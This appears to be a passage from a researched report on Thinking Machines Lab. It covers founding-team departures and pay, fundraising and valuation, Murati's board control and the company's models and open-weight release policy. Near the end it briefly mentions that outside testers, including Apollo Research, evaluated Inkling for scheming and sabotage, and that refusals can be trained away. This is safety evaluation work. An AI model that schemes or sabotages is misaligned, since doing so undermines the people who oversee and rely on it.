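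The company kept growing, from roughly 100 people in January to more than 150 by May, but it was losing the people it had started with.

### Meta's approaches to the company and its staff

Meta considered buying Thinking Machines before hiring away its staff. According to The Next Web, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reportedly offered about $1 billion for the company, and Murati turned him down. An offer that low is hard to believe after the July 2025 seed round, which brought in about $2 billion in cash, so if Zuckerberg made it, he probably did so earlier that year.

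Meta was already spending heavily on AI staff. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

In August, Meta approached more than a dozen researchers at Thinking Machines. Veeravalli writes that several of the pay packages it offered exceeded $200 million. Everyone refused at first, which had not happened when Meta recruited at other labs. The Information reported that Murati sent her staff a flattering news story about the failed recruitment attempt but warned them not to gloat.

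Tulloch had changed his mind by October. He had worked at Meta before, and his package was reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years, a figure The Next Web qualifies with "if accurate". By September 2026 he was leaving Meta too, according to a person briefed on the matter (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). His reasons are unclear.

He had been there for about 11 of the 72 months. If Meta paid the package evenly, he would have received about 15% of it, or $230 million. The payment schedule isn't public, but the headline figure is probably a poor guide to what he was paid.

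Meta's hiring continued in 2026. Gross, who had built Tinker, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in March to lead engineering teams. He had previously worked at Meta and OpenAI.

### Larger and sooner pay

The most direct evidence that staff left for pay comes from a former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines employees. The researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return.

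Some offers to members of Thinking Machines' founding team reached well into nine figures, spread over several years, according to The American Bazaar's summary of the Business Insider report. Sam Agre, who co-founded the recruiting firm People In AI, said he tried to tempt Thinking Machines' ordinary employees with messages advertising $1.5 million in cash "and up". Thinking Machines' careers page listed salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers.

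Established companies can also pay sooner. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have given AI researchers large stock packages with accelerated vesting, which sometimes lets them sell shares within months. OpenAI was not yet a public company in January, but it had talked about listing its shares within a year or two. Thinking Machines had one product in a limited test and no obvious date when employees could sell their shares.

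There are good reasons to doubt that pay explains the departures. Staff had refused enormous offers only five months earlier. When Zoph joined Google, The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* pointed out that pay elsewhere "only goes so far" as an explanation when people already hold valuable shares.

People were also joining Thinking Machines. TechCrunch reviewed LinkedIn profiles for *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* and found that the company had hired more people from Meta than from any other employer. One of them, Weiyao Wang, had spent eight years at Meta. TechCrunch also lists recruits from Apple and from Microsoft's superintelligence team, and suggests that they may have seen more room for growth in a company worth $12 billion.

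### A hypothetical pay comparison

The following example shows how a researcher could prefer a smaller offer to one that includes valuable start-up shares. The researcher and both offers are hypothetical, but the start-up salary is within the range that Thinking Machines advertised.

Suppose an established lab offers someone $20 million over four years, half in cash and half in shares that can be sold immediately. A start-up offers $400,000 a year, or $1.6 million over four years, plus 0.2% of the company, vesting over the same period. Investors have just valued the start-up at $12 billion, so the stake is worth $24 million on paper.

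Her 0.2% stake will shrink as the start-up issues new shares to later investors. If it shrinks by a quarter, she ends up with 0.15%. Suppose the company either fails, leaving her shares worthless, or succeeds, and she sells them when it is worth $40 billion. Success would give her $60 million.

If *p* is the probability of success, the two offers have the same expected value when:

1.6 + 60*p* = 20

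This gives *p* = 18.4 / 60, or about 31%. She should expect to make more at the start-up if she thinks its chance of success is higher than that, and more at the established lab if she thinks it is lower. The answer depends heavily on what success means:

| Value of the company when she sells | Value of her 0.15% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $18 million | None: even certain success pays less |
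| $40 billion | $60 million | 31% |
| $100 billion | $150 million | 12% |

The top row is part of the answer to The Next Web's objection. Her stake is worth more on paper than the rival offer, but she still loses money by choosing the start-up if it only holds its value.

Waiting makes the start-up less attractive. If she gets the $60 million three years after the other lab's money and discounts future money by 10% a year, it is worth about $45 million to her, and the break-even probability rises to 41%. Most people also prefer a certain $20 million to a gamble with the same average payoff, which raises the break-even probability further.

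Vesting affects when she might leave. Start-ups commonly use a one-year cliff, meaning that employees get no shares if they leave in the first year and receive a quarter of them at the first anniversary. Suppose she took the start-up job and, a year later, the established lab offers her $15 million for the remaining three years. If she left the day before the anniversary, she would lose her whole stake, so she should stay if she thinks the start-up's chance of success is above 23%. If she left the day after, she would keep a quarter of the stake, so the threshold rises to 31%. If she puts the chance at 27%, she should stay the day before the anniversary but leave the day after.

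The American Bazaar reports that Thinking Machines had reached its one-year vesting cliff by May 2026. Gross's departure in March fits that timing, since it came about a year after the company's public launch. Tulloch's doesn't, because he probably left before his first anniversary, but a package anywhere near $1.5 billion would have made up for a lot of lost shares. Metz and Schoenholz may have left before or after the cliff, as their start dates and share terms are not public.

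### Limited compute

Kahn and Goldman suggest that researchers may also have left because neo labs cannot get enough chips. Established labs order so many that Nvidia treats them as priority customers, and Google also designs its own. A researcher whose idea needs thousands of chips might want to work at an established lab.

However, neo labs have few customers, so they can use most of their chips for research, while established labs have to divide theirs between research, training the next model and running public products such as ChatGPT.

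The evidence that a shortage of compute drove people out of Thinking Machines is weak. Kahn and Goldman present it as a possibility and quote nobody who left for that reason. Nvidia had invested in the company. In spring 2026, Thinking Machines also signed a multibillion-dollar cloud deal with Google that included Nvidia's latest chips. It was attracting people from Meta, Microsoft and Apple that spring, which would be surprising if its researchers were badly short of chips.

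### Disagreement over what to build

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz disagreed with Murati about the company's direction. The New York Times report reprinted in *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* describes the three as "deeply unhappy" with it and says the company was behind its rivals in releasing products. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the departures were not wholly about Zoph, and that there had been "misalignment on what the company wanted to build".

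The former OpenAI researcher also described frustration inside Thinking Machines over unclear product plans, but added that these problems "have been resolved more recently". If so, people left after the company had dealt with the complaint. The Decoder reported in January that the company planned to release its own models and a consumer voice assistant later in the year.

The three men may have understood the plan but disliked it. Their proposal that Zoph have the final say on technical decisions seems more like an attempt to change the plan than a request to explain it.

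The three men's move to the product side of OpenAI may be another clue to why they left. Kahn and Goldman suggest that the men may have wanted to build products and do more applied research than they could at Thinking Machines. That is plausible, but OpenAI may simply have needed them there.

The dispute over direction was partly about money. The men had urged Murati to strike a deal, and Meta was one possible buyer. A sale to Meta would have given the company's researchers more chips and a very large audience for their work. It would probably also have turned the co-founders' shares into cash or Meta stock.

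There is little sign that product disagreements drove out anyone else. Guy's and O'Connell's reasons for leaving are not public. Gross wrote on LinkedIn that he "had a blast" shaping Tinker, and he stayed until it had shipped. People rarely criticise a former employer on LinkedIn, so his post is only weak evidence that he was content.

### Loyalty to Zoph

Metz and Schoenholz were clearly close to Zoph. They had backed his request for more authority, and they resigned during the meeting at which Murati announced that she had fired him. The firing very probably influenced when they left.

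Zoph's dismissal probably did not cause Metz and Schoenholz to leave. Veeravalli writes that before the Monday meeting, all three had been talking to OpenAI and Meta about joining one of them together. Metz and Schoenholz may well have left within weeks even if Murati had kept Zoph. Wanting to move as a group may be a form of loyalty, but it would also let them keep working with people they trusted, and three experienced researchers can probably negotiate better terms together than separately.

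Loyalty to Zoph explains very little beyond these two men. Tulloch left before Zoph did, and Gross and Chaplot went to companies where Zoph did not work. Weng joined OpenAI in July, a month after Zoph left it. Guy is the only other person on the list who might have followed him. Reports of her move to OpenAI came the next day, but nobody has publicly given loyalty as her reason.

### The claim that OpenAI wanted to disrupt the fundraising

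The former OpenAI researcher who blamed money also suggested that Simo saw a chance to hinder Thinking Machines' fundraising. This theory relies on venture capitalists' dislike of seeing founding team members leave.

OpenAI's leaders also had a difficult history with Murati. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague’s Startup* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Murati had provided Slack screenshots that were used to show the board Altman's alleged failings as a leader. When the board briefly removed him in 2023, she became interim chief executive. This could have given Altman a personal motive, but it is not evidence that he acted on one.

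The researcher's contacts were at Thinking Machines, so this person is a reasonable source on why employees were leaving but a much weaker one on what Simo was thinking. Kahn and Goldman present the claim as a suggestion and report no message or conversation that supports it.

The order of events also counts against it. Veeravalli writes that, by Zoph's account, he contacted Altman about returning as early as October 2025, soon after Tulloch left. If that is right, Zoph made the first approach before the talks at $50 billion, which Veeravalli dates to November. OpenAI could still have timed its later offers to hurt Murati, but it did not start the conversation for that purpose.

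OpenAI had ordinary reasons to want these people, and would probably have wanted them even if Thinking Machines had not been raising money. Palazzolo wrote in The Information that the hires were a win for OpenAI after months of "battering competition" from Google, Anthropic and others. OpenAI regained a former head of its post-training team and two researchers who already knew how the company worked.

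The claim would also explain only why OpenAI made offers, not why employees accepted them. If OpenAI did want to harm Murati's fundraising, it still had to attract her employees with higher pay or work they preferred.

### Departures after the product plan became clear

Thinking Machines announced what it called interaction models in May 2026. According to The American Bazaar, they are meant to take in information and respond at the same time, so that using one is more like a phone call than an exchange of text messages. Murati previewed them in early June, in what *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) calls her first major public appearance in 18 months.

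If confusion about the product had been driving people out, departures should have slowed after that, and they seem to have. Weng is the only person reported by name to have left since May. After Zoph's move to Google in August, The Next Web still put the loss at roughly a third of the founding team, the same share The American Bazaar gave in May. But journalists often reuse old figures, and they mostly report the departures of well-known people.

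Weng gave a different reason, which none of the five explanations covers well. She wrote that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her beyond what her health could sustain, and that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that she had felt guilty about taking sick leave while the company was rushing to release Inkling, its first open-weight model. OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was returning to lead research on using AI to improve AI, a job Ramesh presents as having clearer boundaries than a founder's.

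Pay could also explain the slowdown. By May, many of the people most open to outside offers had already gone. The remaining staff had more to lose by leaving if a new funding round was about to raise the value of their shares. By early November, the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation that could reach $40 billion, according to Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

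Where people went is better evidence of why they left. Of the 13 in Business Insider's count, eight went to Meta or xAI, so neither loyalty to Zoph nor OpenAI's tactics can explain most of the departures. Seven chose Meta, which had made the most aggressive offers. None went to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although both had far more compute than Thinking Machines and a clear line of products. This suggests that people left for pay, though Meta also seems to have approached more of them than any other company did.

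Staff refused offers in August 2025 but left in January, most likely because they had lost confidence in their shares. In August the company had just closed a record seed round. By January it was struggling to raise money at the price it wanted, talks about a sale had failed, and its CTO was preparing to leave. Someone who had put the chance of success at 50% in the summer might have put it at 25% by then, which in the hypothetical example is enough to make the established lab's offer better. Disagreement over the product would have had the same effect, because a researcher who thinks the company is building the wrong thing will also expect its shares to be worth less.

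## What worried investors and what happened to the fundraising

When Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left, Thinking Machines Lab was in talks to raise up to $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. It never announced a deal at that price. Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum in March 2026, and by September the company was discussing a new round at $40 billion or more. By early December, neither the company nor any investor had announced that the round had closed.

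### Why investors were paying for the team

A company with steady revenue keeps much of its value when its managers quit, because its customers go on paying. Thinking Machines had no customers when it raised its $2 billion seed round, as DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b* pointed out. McKay reports in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* that the minimum investment was $50 million and that the company had not revealed what it was building. Fortune (2026) reports that other neo labs also raised large sums before releasing anything.

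*The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) quotes Don Butler, managing director of the venture capital firm Thomvest Ventures, on why an investor might accept this. He thought a company like Microsoft would pay one or two billion dollars for the start-up just to get its staff, a deal known as an acqui-hire. Venture investors usually have a liquidation preference, which entitles them to be repaid before ordinary shareholders receive anything. They could therefore expect to recover their investment at worst, and at best they would own part of "the next Meta, the next Google".

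Butler's worst case depends on someone buying the whole company. With a standard liquidation preference, a $2 billion sale would repay the seed investors in full. But OpenAI hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz directly, so the start-up's shareholders got nothing for them. Their departure also made the remaining team worth less to any future buyer. The investors' other protection was the company's unspent cash.

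Vesting only partly limits key-person risk. Suppose a co-founder has 5% of a company, vesting over four years, and leaves after one. She keeps 1.25%, and the company gets back the other 3.75%. At a $12 billion valuation, the returned shares are worth $450 million, and the company can use them to recruit a replacement. This helps if a good replacement exists, but few people have run post-training on a major model.

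Companies can also buy key-person insurance, but it generally pays out when an executive dies or becomes disabled, not when one joins a competitor. California bans most non-compete agreements, which are another common protection.

### Murati's control over the board

Thinking Machines also asked its seed investors to give Murati unusual power. In spring 2025 The Information reported on documents sent to potential investors, which proposed that her vote on the board equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one.

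Garfinkle also cites The Information's report that the founding team would get supervoting shares, each with 100 times the votes of a standard share. At that ratio, a founding team that owned just 1% of the company's shares could outvote all other shareholders, 100 votes to 99.

Supervoting shares are fairly common. Mark Zuckerberg has them at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Theranos, the failed blood-testing company, also had the 100-to-1 ratio. Lee wrote in *Inside Private Tech Voting Structures* that it might insulate Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from investor pressure.

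Murati's board vote is much rarer. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, an investor for 25 years, told Garfinkle that he had first seen such a term only recently, in another deal. Sands thought it solved a real problem, because investors gain board seats as a company raises more money and can end up controlling it. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it defeats the purpose of a board, since the other directors effectively lose their say on major decisions such as when to sell the company.

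These were proposed terms, and the final ones may differ. Thinking Machines declined to comment on them at the time, and Andreessen Horowitz, which led the round, did not respond.

If the final deal kept these terms, the other directors could not have outvoted Murati on firing Zoph or on selling the company. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz could not have won their argument through the board, so they would have had to persuade her or leave. The terms also increased key-person risk, because investors depended more on Murati's judgement and could not easily replace her.

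Garfinkle notes that such terms can change as a company raises more money. If the company performs poorly, new investors tend to ask for more conventional terms. It isn't public whether the 2026 talks have covered Murati's vote.

### The $50 billion talks and the January departures

Bloomberg reported on 13 November 2025 that Thinking Machines was in early funding talks at a valuation of roughly $50 billion. Reuters' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* (2025) reports that some of Bloomberg's sources thought the valuation could reach $55 billion or $60 billion. The terms could still change, according to the excerpt in OODA Loop's *Murati’s Thinking Machines in Funding Talks at $50 Billion Value*.

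Four days later, The Information reported that the company wanted to raise up to $5 billion. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars* adds that a second source put the target valuation at $50 billion or more.

The company still had not announced a deal when Murati fired Zoph two months later. Woo and Palazzolo wrote in The Information that the timing "couldn't have been more awkward", under a headline about whether investors would still accept a $50 billion valuation. They reported that some existing investors were "rattled", but The Decoder notes that they gave no specifics. No public account describes what any particular investor feared.

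Investors were probably worried that half of the co-founders, including the CTO, had left within four months. The Decoder asked whether investors still had confidence in Murati's leadership. Two weeks after the firing, Veeravalli listed staff retention first among the company's risks and questioned its long-term viability, particularly because it had no revenue.

Neither the company nor any of its main backers appears to have answered the reports publicly.

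### Nvidia's investment in March 2026

Eight weeks later, on 10 March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia had made "a significant investment" in the company, without disclosing the amount or the valuation. No other completed investment in Thinking Machines since the seed round has become public. In the announcement, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, praised the start-up's "world-class team".

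The two companies also agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI computers, starting in early 2027. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The companies would work together on training and serving systems designed for Nvidia's hardware.

The investment is good evidence that Nvidia expected Thinking Machines to survive, but weaker evidence of what the company was worth to anyone else, because Nvidia also benefits when the start-ups it funds buy its chips. An investor with nothing to sell the company might have offered a lower price or declined to invest.

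The agreement probably made a large funding round more urgent. A gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars, many times what Thinking Machines had raised. The announcement does not say who will pay for the computing or whether the start-up will own or rent the machines.

### The $40 billion talks

New fundraising talks became public on 3 September. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, and that Accel was in talks to lead the round.

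The Information soon reported a larger amount, between $5 billion and $6 billion, and added that Nvidia would supply about half. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) points out that many other outlets had already published the smaller figure. The two versions describe very different plans, since $1 billion would cover very little of the cost of a gigawatt. Forkast says Nvidia's investment of roughly $2.5 billion was being discussed separately, so it may not be part of the $5 billion to $6 billion.

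Dina cites a post on X by The Information's Amir Efrati saying that the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the talks. The firm was well placed to know, but it already owned part of the company and would gain from a higher valuation. Accel and Nvidia were also existing shareholders. None of the reports names a new investor willing to buy in at a $40 billion valuation, which would be a better test of the price.

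Стаценко reported that the talks were still going on in early November. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* reported that the company had announced the round and that the earlier talks at $50 billion had collapsed, but DoNews labels the item as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for either claim. The research firm Sacra still lists the company's total funding as $2 billion and its valuation as $12 billion, though that total evidently leaves out Nvidia's March investment.

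Huang's resignation from Nvidia in November made the round less certain. Nvidia had invested $189 billion in AI companies in 2026, according to PitchBook data cited in *Life after Jensen* (Garfinkle, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received $172 billion of that, and the remaining $17 billion went into 27 deals averaging about $630 million each. An investment of $2.5 billion to $3 billion in Thinking Machines would be four to five times that average.

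PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes expected Nvidia to invest less for now under its interim chief executive, Colette Kress. No one has reported that Nvidia has pulled out of the Thinking Machines round, but if it did, Thinking Machines would have to replace about half the money or raise less.

### The share of the company sold in each round

New investors' share is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation. The seed figures below come from Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). For the talks, the table uses $40 billion where reports gave "at least" that amount. It treats the $50 billion as pre-money, though the reports do not specify whether it is pre-money or post-money.

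| Round | Status | Pre-money | New money | Post-money | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, mid-2025 | Completed | $10bn | $2bn | $12bn | 16.7% |
| November 2025 | Talks only | $50bn | $5bn | $55bn | 9.1% |
| Nvidia, March 2026 | Completed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| September 2026, first report | Talks only | $40bn | $1bn | $41bn | 2.4% |
| September 2026, updated report | Talks only | $40bn | $5bn to $6bn | $45bn to $46bn | 11.1% to 13.0% |

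A deal valuing the company at $40 billion before new investment would make existing shares worth about 3.3 times as much as in the seed round, which valued it at $12 billion after investment. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* calls this a fourfold increase because it starts from the seed round's $10 billion pre-money valuation. That overstates shareholders' gain by including the $2 billion in cash that seed investors put in.

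The stake that seed investors bought for $2 billion would be worth about $6.7 billion on paper at a $40 billion valuation and about $8.3 billion at $50 billion. These figures don't include the effect of any new shares issued to Nvidia and employees.

The lower price would not make raising money much more expensive. To raise $5 billion, the company would have to sell 11.1% of itself instead of 9.1%.

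### Whether the departures lowered the price

The valuation under discussion for Thinking Machines fell by a fifth between November 2025 and September 2026, while the valuations of other AI companies rose steeply. In November 2026, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), two and a half times the $500 billion at which its employees had sold shares in October 2025.

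Some younger labs' valuations rose even faster. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October at a $6 billion valuation, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Mirendil, whose chief executive came from Google DeepMind, launched in June at a valuation of about $1 billion and was reportedly discussing a $5 billion valuation by September. It raised $1 billion in November without disclosing its valuation (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*).

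These comparisons suggest that something held Thinking Machines back, and the departures are an obvious candidate. But the comparisons probably exaggerate the effect, because it is easier for a lab's valuation to grow from $1 billion to $5 billion than from $12 billion to $60 billion, and labs that raise money at disappointing valuations tend not to publicise it.

The $50 billion was also only a figure from early talks, and no investor is known to have made a firm offer at that price. The talks might have failed even if Zoph had stayed, because the company still had no revenue. Tulloch had left before the talks became public, so investors knew Meta could hire away a co-founder. Forkast confused the asking price with a completed deal when it called $40 billion "a significant correction from the company's previous fundraise." The previous completed round with a known price valued the company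 at $12 billion.

There is also a good case that the departures mattered little in the end. By September, four of the six co-founders had left. Business Insider's count of 13 founding-team departures was out of 42 people, according to a repost by newscontroller (2026). Existing investors were still discussing a price more than three times that of the seed round. They may have cared more about Murati, the remaining staff and the models the company released that summer than about the people who had left. A rising market would also have helped.

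The departures most likely delayed Thinking Machines' fundraising by several months. In November 2025 the company wanted $5 billion, and a year later it was still trying to raise about that much. It is much harder to tell how much the departures lowered its valuation, because the company also released new products and the market rose in the meantime. The best evidence would be the valuation at which Nvidia invested in March 2026, since Nvidia agreed to it within eight weeks of the departures and before those releases.

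## Soumith Chintala as CTO and what Thinking Machines built afterwards

Soumith Chintala replaced Zoph as CTO of Thinking Machines Lab on 14 January 2026. Until then, the company had offered only a service for adapting other developers' models. Over the next ten months it previewed a model for live conversation and released four language models of its own.

### Chintala and PyTorch

Chintala is best known for co-creating PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build and train models. He grew up in Hyderabad and earned a master's degree at New York University, where he worked in the lab of the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, according to AI Engineer's *Soumith Chintala*. He then spent 11 years at Meta, almost eight of them leading PyTorch.

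PyTorch automates the central calculation in training. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and predicts *w* times its input. If *w* is 2 and the input is 3, it predicts 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 6, so lowering *w* a little reduces it, and lowering *w* to 1.94 cuts it to about 0.67. Training a large model requires a slope like this for each of its billions of parameters at every step. PyTorch computes these slopes and runs the arithmetic on graphics chips, so researchers only have to write the prediction.

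Researchers liked PyTorch because it runs line by line, like ordinary Python. Google's rival system, TensorFlow, originally made them describe the whole calculation before running it, which made mistakes harder to find. Once most researchers were publishing PyTorch code, newcomers had a good reason to use it too. *PyTorch Creator Soumith Chintala Announces Departure from Meta After 11 Years*, by saikatsg, quotes Chintala's farewell to Meta, in which he gave his own figure of over 90% for PyTorch's adoption in AI. PyTorch's dominance is not in serious doubt, although Google mostly uses its own newer software, JAX.

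Chintala built tools that other people use to train models, and his public record includes nothing comparable to Zoph's work running post-training for ChatGPT. But he has also done research on models, including a widely cited 2015 paper, written with Alec Radford and Luke Metz, on generating images with neural networks.

Chintala had joined the company only in November 2025, according to Telecom Live's *Meet the new Indian-origin CTO of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines*. Murati therefore already had a replacement at the company when she fired Zoph, though nothing public suggests she hired Chintala for that purpose. In her post, quoted by New India Abroad, she called him "a brilliant and seasoned leader" and "a major contributor to our team", but did not describe what he would do as CTO. On his web page, Chintala says his focus at Thinking Machines and New York University is AI infrastructure,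 AI research and robotics.

One might infer from Chintala's background that his appointment meant a turn towards infrastructure, with the company selling tools and leaving others to train large models. If so, Tinker should have grown while the company's own models came late or not at all.

### Tinker after its launch

Tinker grew, and by November 2026 it had a public price list, which TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) summarises. Training the company's newest model cost $1.50 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, or $3.00 for jobs that used very long passages. At the lower rate, training it once on 100 million tokens, roughly 75 million English words, cost $150. The company was also testing a service for running finished models, so customers would not need to rent machines elsewhere.

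In August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits to study the safety of open-weight models. Tinker's revenue and customer numbers are not public, so it is hard to tell how well it sells.

The company launched Tinker in October 2025, a month before Chintala arrived, so it isn't evidence of a change of direction under him. The larger change in 2026 was letting customers fine-tune the company's own models on Tinker, starting with Inkling in July. To demonstrate this, the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e", which instructions alone could not reliably achieve. Inkling wrote the training data, a test and the code, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights.

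### Interaction models

The company's first model of its own was meant to make talking to AI more like talking to a person. Most voice assistants take turns with the user. A separate component guesses when the user has finished speaking, and the model then responds, taking in nothing new until it is done. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, gives the example of asking an assistant to count push-ups. It might answer "Sure thing!" and then stay silent because it is waiting to hear something.

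Every 200 milliseconds, the company's preview model, TML-Interaction-Small, processes the latest audio, video and text and generates 200 milliseconds of output, which can be speech or silence. These short intervals allow the model to translate while someone is still talking, or speak up when something changes on camera.

The model has to respond too quickly to reason for long, so it passes harder questions and the full conversation to a second model in the background. It keeps talking while it waits, then works the results into the conversation.

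This design relies on frequent tiny requests, which existing software for running language models handles badly because each one has a fixed overhead. The company's engineers solved this by keeping each conversation in the chip's memory and adding every new slice to it. They contributed a version of the method to SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

In the company's tests, the model was the quickest to reply and by far the best at handling interruptions and background speech. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.0 did better on a test of reasoning and following spoken instructions, but only when it took extra time to reason.

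| | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | GPT-Realtime-2.0, most reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s | 0.57 s |
| Handling of interruptions and other speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Reasoning and instructions (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 26.8% |

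Long sessions quickly fill the model's context, the material it can take into account at once, because a ten-minute conversation contains 3,000 slices. The model also needs a reliable internet connection, and the company's larger models were still too slow to work this way.

Murati previewed interaction models in a Bloomberg interview in June. She also reflected on the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman and argued that the AI industry has too few structural checks, according to Dina. The argument was awkward for her because her own company had reportedly asked its seed investors to let her outvote the rest of its board.

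In May, the company planned a limited preview within months and a wider release later in 2026. The two language models it released in November accept text and images but not audio, so its main line of models does not yet include live conversation.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines released its first full language model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model.

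In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, whereas an ordinary model passes every token through all its main parameters. The router learns in training which experts to use, and the experts rarely match human subjects such as law or chemistry.

This saves a lot of computing. By a common rule of thumb, a model does two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. That comes to 82 billion operations for Inkling. Using all its parameters would take 1.95 trillion, about 24 times as many. But all the experts have to be in memory, since any of them may be needed for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up almost two terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold, so most people would have to pay someone else to run Inkling even though anyone can download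 it.

The company trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The Decoder reported that it generated some of the training data with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Raschka, a researcher who analyses model architectures, put Inkling in the same size class as Kimi K2.5 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, but pointed out several features in its design that he had seen less often.

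Thinking Machines Lab admitted in *Inkling* (2026) that its model was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company was betting that businesses would care more about a model they could customise. There was also room for a new Western open model. Wheatley (2026) wrote in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* that Western open models lagged far behind Chinese ones, and that Meta's shift away from openness had made this worse.

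Independent tests supported the company's modest description. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave Inkling a score of 41 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The firm called it "the new leading U.S. open weights model" (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but the best Chinese models still scored higher.

On Design Arena, where people compare web apps without knowing which model made them, Inkling scored 1,257. The top model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 1,333, and GLM-5.2 scored 1,275. If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale, people would prefer Claude's app to Inkling's about 61% of the time and GLM's about 53% of the time.

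Researchers who spoke to mtslive for *Thinky's Twinky Inkling* found the model reasonably competent across benchmarks and particularly good with audio and images for an open model. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he expected from an American lab and that the document on training data contained "almost nothing of interest". That is disappointing from a company founded partly to share knowledge about training, although it had published plenty of engineering detail on its interaction model.

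Several companies, including Databricks and Together, offered to run Inkling for customers, according to NeuronFeed. Doubleword, a smaller host, stopped on 30 October and recommended Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra instead, according to its *Inkling-NVFP4* page. One host's decision is weak evidence of low demand, especially since Thinking Machines had by then released a much cheaper model that was nearly as good.

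### Inkling-Small and the staged release of weights

That cheaper model was Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. It scored 40 on the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). It did slightly better than Inkling on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (31.6% against 29.7%), but it did clearly worse on a simulated banking task (15.5% against 23.7%) and had less factual knowledge.

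Much of Inkling-Small's strength came from post-training, Zoph's speciality. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) explains that the company trained an early version partly by distillation, in which the small model writes answers and learns from the larger model's assessment of them. The company then ran two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

The company published Inkling's weights on the day it announced the model, but held back Inkling-Small's for two weeks until it had finished testing. It released them on 30 July, and the next day Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) set out a general policy. Because nobody can take back published weights, and people can train away a model's refusals, the company would widen access in steps, for example by first offering a model only through its own monitored service, and open the weights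 when the evidence supported it.

Before releasing Inkling, it had brought in four outside testers:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

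The company also fine-tuned Inkling to see how dangerous someone could make it. It concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This standard is relative, so it offers less reassurance as the most capable open models become more dangerous.

### The second generation

Thinking Machines applied the policy to Inkling 2 Small, which it launched on 5 November with closed weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests. The model has 594 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion per token.

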